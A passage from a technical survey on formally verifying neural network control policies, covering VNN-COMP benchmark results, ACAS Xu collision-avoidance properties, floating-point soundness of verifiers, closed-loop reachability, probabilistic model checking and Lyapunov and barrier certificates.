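Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Besides the rules about distant and head-on intruders, one requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and another forbids advising a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. VNN-COMP tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 questions in total. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

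In 2025, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. One of these tools, nnenum, took one to three seconds on most questions, including 0.9 seconds to start up. α,β-CROWN usually took six to nine seconds, including about six to start up. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, as nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor.

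Reluplex ran out of time checking the rule against strong turns at large vertical separation. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, while NeuralSAT needed 95. A tool's speed on one question therefore does not reliably predict its speed on another.

Two of the properties require that the advisory not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved both for 42 networks and left out the other three. The competition includes all 45, and those three fail both properties. The three networks handle encounters in which the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for some time, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. The fault is probably in applying the properties to those networks, which a verifier cannot detect.

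### How large a network can be verified?

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers scored the tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants voted to include, and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, and the table gives its results on six benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs | Questions answered |
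|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Classifying messages to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ViT | Labelling small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Labelling small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Labelling photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
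| VGG-16 | Labelling photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights matters less than the type of network and the size of X. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its questions allow a change to only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were harder to verify, because they contain operations that straight lines approximate badly. The scores for ViT and CIFAR-100 understate the tools' ability, because the designers removed the questions that basic CROWN could answer.

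One of the two safeNLP networks screens medical questions put to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the results and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same label. Across both networks, the answer was yes for 433 boxes and no for 647. Neither answer directly supports a claim about patients, because a new wording of the question may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

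Most policies in the verification literature are closer in size to ACAS Xu than to VGG-16. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on small ReLU policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. Many methods performed about equally well on ACAS Xu, but on these policies, methods based on linear bounds outperformed the exact solvers as the number of questions grew. This is encouraging for verifying a policy at thousands of states, although these are simple control tasks and the questions concern only sensor noise.

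The competition grew again in 2026, to 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN came first again, according to Ladner and colleagues. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Good verifiers are evidently becoming much easier to write, but it is less clear who will check that they are correct.

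### Mapping the whole unsafe region

A counterexample gives an engineer one bad input, but engineers usually want all of them. Unsafe-region mapping computes the full set of inputs in X that lead to an output in Y. The engineer can then collect more training data from that region, build a component that keeps the policy out of it, or estimate how often real encounters would enter it, which the violation rate does not measure.

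An exact method describes the region as a collection of many-sided shapes, one or more for each on-off pattern that produces a violation. The number of shapes grows quickly and can exhaust memory. Approximate methods use branch and bound to fill the region with simpler shapes, and some use sampling to decide whether a piece is unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues report that the exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, on a network that gives vertical collision avoidance advice. Three approximate methods each covered a little over 90 per cent of the unsafe region. PREMAP took 12.8 seconds with no error, ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02 per cent, and RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent.

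The formation-flying policy was harder. PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 79 per cent of the unsafe region, while RF-ProVe covered 90 per cent in 66 seconds.

Finding 90 per cent of the unsafe region is enough for debugging, but not for declaring the rest of X safe, because the rest still contains the other 10 per cent. To declare it safe, an engineer needs a set that is certain to contain every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones. Methods for computing such sets exist, but Marzari and colleagues say they still do not scale well to large policies.

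### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. To look for them, the α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark in which every question has a counterexample that common search methods tend to miss. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 questions, which is less impressive because its own team designed them. More worryingly, NeuralSAT reported the property as proved in 12 cases, and another tool, CORA, did so in 18. The designers regard any such result as a likely bug.

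A verdict of "proved" may also rest on weaker evidence than a proof. On the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, the tool NNV reported that 190 properties held, while α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools conflict on at least 19. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million for rounding, they marked 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong. This is probably because, for large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore check which method produced it, and preferably run a second verifier that works differently.

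Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a property of a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In the common 32-bit format, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸, and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0 instead of 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between processors and software libraries.

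Errors of this kind are usually tiny, but a dishonest developer could make them large. Add a term to the earlier example:

d = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2(ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ − x).

In real arithmetic the bracket is always zero, so d is still at least 0.5 and a verifier can correctly prove the property. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the software adds in the order written, x is lost to rounding when it is added to 10⁸, and the bracket equals −x. At x = 1 the deployed network outputs −1.5, so the aircraft gets the dangerous advisory.

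Ordinary networks also have borderline cases. During the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 organisers responded by running every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. The input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample does not count against a rival that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because it makes the results repeatable without settling which answer is right.

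A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in 2025 and 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor. They do not claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest tools rely on.

A verifier that rounds carefully may still not account for rounding in the deployed policy. To account for it, an engineer can calculate the largest rounding error the policy could make and require d to exceed that error rather than just zero. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. In the unrigged version of the example, this limit is less than a millionth, so the proven margin of 0.5 is ample. In the rigged version, the limit is about 70, so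 the proof fails, as it should. The calculation must cover every layer, and it must use the actual hardware's order of addition unless the limit holds for any order.

Another option is to deploy the policy in integer arithmetic, which gives the same result regardless of the order in which numbers are added, as long as none grows too large to store. The engineer then has to verify the integer version, since converting the weights changes the network.

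Verifiers could also produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require certificates eventually. An auditor would then have to trust only the checker, not α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or the complex solvers that *No Soundness in the Real World* warns about. But the checker would still accept a certificate for the rigged example if the proof assumed real-number arithmetic, so the auditor would also need the rounding calculation.

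## Can a proof cover a whole sequence of decisions?

A flight can go wrong even if every decision in it passes verification. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The network could still alternate between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn every second, so that the aircraft flew almost straight into the intruder even though every advisory satisfied the property.

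To prove that a whole sequence of decisions is safe, the verifier needs a model of the environment as well as the network. Let π(s) be the policy's action in state s, and E(s, a) the next state after action a is taken in s. Each step moves the system from s to E(s, π(s)), and a closed-loop proof has to show that repeating this step never leads from a starting state to an unsafe one.

### Following the states forward

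Forward reachability starts with the set R₀ of all possible starting states and computes where they can be one step later:

Rₜ₊₁ = {E(s, π(s)) : s in Rₜ}.

If none of the reachable sets up to step T contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for T steps. The exact sets soon become complicated because different parts of a set receive different advisories and move apart. Verifiers replace each set with a simpler over-approximation, and the extra states this adds at one step carry over into the next.

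Suppose a policy spaces arriving aircraft. Let x be the difference in miles between the actual gap and the required one, and suppose the policy removes half of it every minute. The correction is −0.5x, so the next difference is 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten minutes. But a verifier that bounds the correction separately gives it a range of −0.5 to 0.5. Adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5, because the calculation ignores how the correction depends on x. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 miles either way after ten minutes, which is a correct bound but too loose to be useful.

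Linear bounds on the network preserve the link between state and action, and in this example they would give the exact answer. Real networks are nonlinear, so each step still adds some slack. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Everett and colleagues that propagates sets of states through the policy and environment in this way. Its bounds loosen as the horizon grows, so the verifier has to split the starting set into smaller pieces, which takes time.

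*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) applies forward reachability to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The method over-approximates the networks and the aircraft's motion, and it verified that both systems are safe under the modelled conditions.

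The proof for HorizontalCAS is limited in scope. Bak and Tran point out that the system has fewer networks than ACAS Xu, with half as many units in each layer, and that they fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Even so, analysing 74 million pieces took 227 processor hours. The method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, but Bak and Tran left these out of their analysis. Other researchers have used forward reachability on the ACAS Xu networks themselves, but only for particular encounters with small sets of starting states.

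### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover every starting state and every speed in the ACAS Xu operating range, so they worked backwards. They started from every possible near mid-air collision between two aircraft and identified which states could have led there one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from an ordinary start to a near mid-air collision. If every branch ends before reaching such a state, no such path exists.

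A neural network is easy to run forwards but hard to reverse. Bak and Tran avoided reversing it by rounding the state before the network receives it. In their coarsest version, positions are rounded to squares 500 feet wide, speeds to bands of 100 feet per second and headings to bands of 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values get the same advisory, which the verifier finds by running the network once. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed rounding to verify single decisions.

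The search repeats four steps:

1. Take a set of states and assume which advisory the aircraft followed to get there.
2. Run the aircraft's motion backwards for one second. For a known turn rate this is a linear calculation, so the result is exact.
3. Go through the cells that the earlier set touches. For each of the five advisories that might have been in force before, run the corresponding network on the cell.
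4. Keep the cells where the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1, and repeat from there.

The coarsest grid divides the collisions into 1,267,200 cases: 4 squares, 11 bands for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion.

A collision in the rounded system may not happen in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks. They made the cells smaller and searched again whenever the aircraft missed each other in the replay. They proved that this process ends either with a collision in the original system or with a proof of safety that applies to the rounded system but not to the original networks.

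Even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, the search found a collision within a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one encounter, the network issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range, or an advisory not to turn, might fix this.

In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder was catching up from behind and the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the network turned the ownship back into it. Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces near mid-air collisions in simulation, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

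Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety, and succeeded for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

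The proven range is about 590 to 710 knots, which is faster than airliners and most unmanned aircraft normally cruise. Limiting the intruder to low speeds instead did not rule out collisions. In one collision, the intruder flew at 390.1 feet per second and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. The angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees at that point, although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

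Even the successful proof has a gap, because the analysis checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, close by 2,400 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that standard methods, which slightly enlarge the starting sets, could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

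Random testing can miss these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, mostly between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. None of these collisions had an ownship faster than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 881.6. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per batch. At that rate, about 93 batches in 100 would contain no collisions, so a tester who ran one batch could truthfully report a failure rate below two in a million for a policy that still had the fault.

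These results concern networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and they do not show that the prototype's original table is unsafe.

The method may be useful for certification. If engineers leave the rounding step in the deployed system, the proof applies to that system, though its advice is usually slightly worse. The verifier only has to run the network, so the network's size and type do not matter. To compare with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the same two values and proved the larger, rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. But the method needs a policy with few inputs. A treatment policy with 20 laboratory values, each rounded to ten levels, has 10²⁰ cells.

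### Proofs with no time limit

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that training considers only runs of finite length, while a deployed policy may run indefinitely. Forward reachability up to step T also covers only finite runs. Mathematical induction can cover runs of any length. If every starting state is safe, and every safe state leads to another safe state, the system is safe forever.

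Simple induction often fails because of states that are safe but never occur. Suppose the gap between two aircraft must stay at least 3 miles and can shrink by at most 1 mile a minute. Whenever the gap is below 5 miles, the policy orders the second aircraft to slow down, and a minute later the gap stops shrinking. From a gap of 3.5 miles with no order in effect, the next gap could be 2.5 miles, so the induction fails. But the 3.5-mile state can't arise without an order in effect, because the gap a minute earlier was at most 4.5 miles and the policy would already have given the order.

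k-induction excludes such states by looking at k consecutive steps. The verifier proves that the first k states are safe, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. Here k = 2 is enough. If the earlier of two gaps was below 5 miles, the order is now working and the gap will not shrink. If it was 5 miles or more, the present gap is at least 4 miles and the next is at least 3. An initial gap of at least 5 miles makes the first two states safe, which completes the proof. With a neural policy, each extra step adds another copy of the network to the problem, so the method is practical only if a small k suffices. Amir and colleagues used it on their networking policies.

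Another approach is to find a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that the policy never leaves. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, credit Bacci and colleagues (2021) with the first such method for neural policies over unlimited time. That method represents the set as a collection of many-sided shapes and uses mixed-integer programming to bound the policy's behaviour inside them.

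A proof can also separate the physics from the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a formal language for reasoning about computer decisions together with continuous motion. The paper starts from an existing proof about vertical collision avoidance, which establishes which advisories are safe in each state, however long the encounter lasts. The verifier then only has to check that each single decision by the network is one of those safe advisories, without following the aircraft and the network together.

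This took 0.35 hours for one of the vertical networks and 0.28 hours for another, and both were safe. The method also found an unsafe reversal, in which a network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to prove the permitted set first, which is feasible for two aircraft whose motion follows simple equations but much harder for a patient.

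Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted how the intruder could fly. They treat the encounter as a game in which both aircraft choose their own manoeuvres, and prove that the ownship has a strategy that avoids a collision whatever the intruder does within the model's limits. Some of their models cover any number of advisories over unlimited time. The proof shows that a safe strategy exists, but not that a particular network follows it, so the network would still need its own check.

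Engineers can also change the design so that an existing proof still applies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Safety Nets, which combine a compressed network with a lookup table to use little memory while keeping the provable correctness of the original advisory table. If the pair gives the same advisory as the original table in every state, any closed-loop proof about that table also holds for the pair.

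### Probabilities over many steps

Probabilistic model checking can calculate how likely a bad outcome is when pilots may respond late or equipment may fail. The engineer supplies a model with a finite number of states and writes the requirement in a formal language such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the probability.

Take a policy that handles a conflict between two aircraft. At each step it resolves the conflict with probability 0.9, the conflict persists with probability 0.09, and with probability 0.01 it becomes a loss of separation. The requirement is that the chance of ever losing separation should be at most 1 per cent, which in PCTL is

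P≤0.01 [F loss],

where F means "eventually". Let p be the probability of an eventual loss. Either the loss happens at this step, or the conflict persists and the situation starts again:

p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so p = 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.011.

The risk is about 1.1 per cent, so the policy fails the requirement. It would have met a 1 per cent limit on risk for the next step alone.

To verify a trained policy, the program needs the probability of moving from each state to each other state while the policy is in charge. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, this is

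P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. If a policy climbs with probability 0.3, and climbing leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that route contributes 0.06. Gross and Spieker begin at the starting state and add only states that the policy can reach, then pass the result to Storm.

The largest model, based on the video game *Crazy Climber*, had 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into building the model, because the network has to be run on every state. The policy network had two layers of 1,024 units, which makes it far larger than an ACAS Xu network, but its size matters little because the method only queries the network.

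The game also shows why the verifier must check the policy as it will run. Gross and Spieker compared their method with an earlier one that assumes the policy always takes its most likely action. Under that assumption, the probability of a collision in *Crazy Climber* was 0. When the policy instead sampled actions from its learned probabilities, the probability of a collision was 1. If a hospital tested a treatment policy in one mode and deployed it in the other, the test result would not be valid for the deployed policy.

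The main limitation is that the method needs separate, countable states, while distances and blood pressures vary continuously. MOSAIC, from Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handles continuous states by grouping them into boxes. In their experiments, the hardware carried out each action twice with probability 0.2. Verifying seven steps of a policy that balances a pendulum required up to about 225,000 boxes and took roughly 50 minutes. For a pole on a moving cart, the figures were about 75,000 boxes and 30 minutes.

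Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to policies that choose actions at random. Within one region of states, such a policy might brake with a probability anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Their model keeps the whole interval and computes the failure probability for its worst values. If the intervals are too wide, the program splits the region. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and the table gives some of the results.

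| Task | Steps | States in the model | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Following a car, coarse regions | 7 | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Following a car, fine regions | 7 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

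The car-following results differ by a factor of 20 for the same task. A bound of 0.62 therefore means only that the coarse analysis could not rule out that a crash was likely. The horizons are also short, typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Seven ACAS Xu advisories would cover seven seconds of a flight in which a collision may take 159 seconds to develop. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies probabilistic verification to collision avoidance itself, using networks based on VerticalCAS with nine possible advisories and one decision per second.

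### Policies with memory

Most of these methods assume that a policy's action depends only on the current state, and Gross and Spieker list this as a requirement of their method. For a policy with memory, the verifier must also handle false alarms from memory states that no real history produces.

Suppose a treatment policy stores a patient's lowest blood pressure so far and the latest one. If each can be anywhere from 50 to 120, a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately will include a lowest value of 80 with a latest value of 60, which is impossible because the lowest value would then be 60 or less. If the policy gives an unsafe dose for that combination, the verifier will raise a false alarm. An engineer can prevent this by adding the rule that the lowest value never exceeds the latest. The numbers in a trained network's memory rarely have such clear meanings, so nobody knows which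 rules to add.

One solution is to analyse a fixed number of steps as if they were one long network. This covers disturbances to the observations during those steps, but not everything that might have happened earlier. Another solution is to replace the memory with a finite number of states, so that a model checker can handle it. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the memory. Ten stored numbers with ten levels each give ten billion combinations, and trained networks often store dozens or hundreds of numbers.

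### Several policies at once

For a team of cooperating policies, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as at least one member breaking its own property. The verifier can then check the members separately and in parallel. This is efficient, but it works only if the team's requirement consists of every member satisfying its own property.

Proving that each policy is safe on its own often does not prove that the policies are safe together. For example, two policies might control neighbouring sectors of airspace, each proved never to send an aircraft to an altitude that it observes to be occupied. If both observe that 24,000 feet is free near the boundary and send an aircraft there at the same moment, the two aircraft lose separation even though each policy has satisfied its property.

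A joint analysis would find this fault, but the number of combinations grows too fast for large groups. It takes less computation to give each policy a stricter rule, chosen so that the group is safe if every policy follows its own rule. For example, one policy might use only odd thousands of feet near the boundary and the other only even thousands. The verifier can then check each policy against its own rule, and a short separate proof shows that aircraft following the rules can't meet. This makes the policies less flexible, because they must sometimes refuse a safe altitude.

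Policies with opposing goals are even harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues note that the verifier then has to consider the worst that an opponent might do, which changes what the guarantee means. An intruder aircraft that flies freely, as in the model of Cleaveland and colleagues, is one such opponent, even if its pilot has no hostile intent.

### When the environment model is wrong

Every closed-loop proof depends on a model of what happens after each action. For the spacing policy, the model was that the difference x becomes 0.5x after a minute. Suppose the model also lets wind shift the gap by up to 0.1 mile each minute. The difference then settles within 0.2 mile, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a verifier can correctly prove that it ends up below 0.5 mile. But if real wind can shift the gap by 0.3 mile, the difference can reach 0.6 mile, so the conclusion is false for the real aircraft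 even though the proof is correct for the model.

Engineers who lack equations for the environment can learn a model from data and add a margin for its errors. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) trains a neural network to predict how the state changes, then assumes that the true change differs from the prediction by no more than a set margin. The verifier follows every state within that margin. The proof is only as reliable as the margin, which is hard to estimate.

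*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) estimates the margin by resampling. It produces 100 alternative versions of a simple linear model and takes their largest deviation from the main one. The paper calls this bound conservative, but resampling can reveal only the uncertainty within the collected data, so if the data contain no storms, none of the 100 versions will show how the aircraft behaves in one.

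Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use Gaussian process regression to attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is usually larger where data are scarce, which suits verification better than one margin for all states. They convert the result into a finite-state MDP with uncertain transition probabilities and check it against requirements that extend over time.

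In *RAVE*, Guo, Lee and colleagues address unknown environments and policies that do not always take the same action in the same state. They add an approximation strategy for each problem to existing verifiers, prove that the combination guarantees safety while the policy runs, and test it on three reinforcement learning tasks. This extends verification to more realistic policies. But a finite set of observations cannot fully determine an unknown environment, so any such guarantee still rests on assumptions about unobserved cases.

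Developers can also train a policy so that its safety is easier to prove. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with verification so that, for example, a drone reaches its goal quickly and provably avoids obstacles for its first 50 steps. The proof uses a neural network to model the environment, so it holds for the real drone only if that network describes the drone's flight accurately.

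Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a whole set of possible ones. Engineers can measure the winds and turn rates that a set for aircraft should include, but patient records may be biased. If sicker patients received more of a drug and died more often, a model fitted to their records may wrongly predict that the drug raises the risk of death, and resampling the same records will repeat the error. A verifier could then prove that a low-dose policy keeps simulated patients alive, even though real patients who needed more of the drug would die.

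## How can stability be certified and safety enforced during operation?

Following a system's states forwards or backwards gets harder with every step. Control engineers have long avoided this by looking for a certificate, a function that gives every state a number, and proving that a single step always moves the number in the right direction. By induction, the proof covers runs of any length. When nobody can find a certificate for a policy, engineers can still add a component that checks the policy's actions during operation and replaces the dangerous ones.

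### Lyapunov functions

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which a system converges to its target. The system is asymptotically stable if it also stays close to the target whenever it starts close enough.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps, from a state x to a next state x′:

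- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V(x′) is less than V(x) at every state except the target.

V works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction drains the energy, so the ball comes to rest at the bottom.

Suppose a drone's sideways distance from its track, x metres, grows by a fifth every second unless the policy applies a correction u:

x′ = 1.2x + u.

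If the policy is u = −0.5x, then x′ = 0.7x. Take V = x². It is zero on the track, positive elsewhere, and falls by x² − 0.49x² = 0.51x² each second, so the drone is stable. If it starts 1 metre off, it is within 3 centimetres of the track after ten seconds.

A neural network would only approximate −0.5x. Suppose a verifier has proved the single-decision property that the network's output is within 0.06 of −0.5x for every x between −1 and 1. Then |x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.06. At 0.5 metres from the track, the next distance is at most 0.41 metres, so V falls. At 0.2 metres, the next distance can be 0.2 metres again, so V may not fall. The proof therefore guarantees that the drone settles within 20 centimetres of the track, but not that it settles on the track.

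Proofs about real networks often have a similar gap around the target. The decrease in V shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, so even slightly loose bounds cannot prove that V decreases there. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from verification and acknowledge that the result does not establish asymptotic stability. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the same limitation in an earlier design.

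A separate argument can cover the gap near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) studies a controller that must hold an iron ball at a fixed height, a system with three state variables. A solver checked the Lyapunov conditions over a wide region. Close to the target, the paper uses a linear approximation of the system, for which a standard calculation shows that small deviations die out.

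### Is the policy with the best reward stable?

A policy that maximises reward can still be unstable. Long and colleagues use the example x′ = 2x + u, where each step has a cost of x² + u² and the policy minimises the total discounted cost. The best policy is stable only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.2, their formula gives u ≈ −0.62x and so x′ ≈ 1.38x. The deviation x grows by 38 per cent at every step because a correction adds to the cost immediately, while most of the cost of a large deviation comes later and is heavily discounted. Developers normally choose a γ much closer to 1, but a high reward alone does not prove stability.

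Reinforcement learning produces a natural candidate for V, the value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. With discounting, however, the value function may not fall at every step. In the same example, a standard correction to it proves stability only for γ above 0.809, although the policy is stable from γ = 1/3 upwards.

Long and colleagues therefore relax the third condition. V may rise temporarily if a weighted average of its values over the next M steps is lower than its present value. If V goes from 10 to 11 and then to 6, it fails the usual condition but passes this one with M = 2 and equal weights, because the average of 11 and 6 is 8.5. With M = 2, the proof holds for γ above 0.623, and larger values of M lower this threshold toward 1/3.

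One way to certify a neural policy is to add a second network to the learned value function and train that network until the relaxed condition holds. This method reportedly certified policies on standard simulated control tasks. Training the policy and the certificate together made it possible to formally verify larger regions than with the one-step condition.

### Barrier functions

Safety can be proved with a barrier function B that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. The proof shows that no step leads from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive. If the drone must stay within 1 metre of its track, B = x² − 1 meets these conditions. From any distance up to 1 metre, the next distance is at most 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 metres.

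This proof would hold for a much less accurate network. If the error were as large as 0.3, the next distance would still be at most 1 metre, so the drone would never leave its corridor. The Lyapunov argument would then show only that the drone settles within 1 metre, which the barrier has already established.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) combines Lyapunov and barrier functions to prove that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. The certificate is a function V that is at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, where α > β. Whenever the system is outside the goal and V is at most β, V falls by at least ε > 0 in the next step. V therefore never reaches α, and because V cannot fall forever, the system must reach the goal.

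That may take a long time. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, although most of the spacecraft policies they simulated docked in 50 to 60 steps. An engineer who needs the policy to meet a deadline would have to prove separately that it does.

### Training a certificate and checking it

For the drone, it is easy to guess V = x². For most neural policies nobody can guess a certificate, so developers train a second network to serve as one:

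1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, or train it to imitate a simple linear controller.
2. Train the certificate network, usually together with the policy, until the conditions hold at every sampled state.
3. Ask a verifier whether the conditions hold at every state in the region.
4. If the verifier returns a counterexample, add it and similar states to the training data and return to step 2.

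Suppose the drone's policy starts with a weak correction, u = −0.1x, so that x′ = 1.1x. The verifier might return x = 0.5, where V rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. Further training then strengthens the correction.

The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexample. The final proof depends only on the verifier and the model of the environment, so the lack of guarantees from training does not weaken it. If the loop never ends, the policy's stability remains undecided, because training can fail to find a certificate even when the policy is stable.

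Much recent work tries to make the loop finish sooner. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use networks designed so that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the verifier needs to check only whether V falls. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) search for counterexamples during training with a fast method that can miss some, and run the slow verifier only after training.

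### How large a system can be certified?

Yang and colleagues also found that earlier methods imposed a stricter condition than necessary and certified a smaller region than they could have. Those methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box, but certified only the largest region of the form "V below some limit" that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only within the region they certify, and let the edge of the box form part of that region's boundary. In their two-dimensional example, the old method certifies a circle inside a square, while the new one certifies the whole square, which is 27 per cent larger.

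The table gives their verification times. When a policy does not observe the whole state, the verifier must also track the error in the state estimate, which doubles the number of dimensions.

| System | What the policy observes | Dimensions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and speed | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
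| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Six distance readings | 8 | 8.9 hours |

Yang and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the number of dimensions. They also found that an earlier team's verification of a six-dimensional aircraft model had skipped parts of the region. Once corrected, that team's program could no longer complete the proof.

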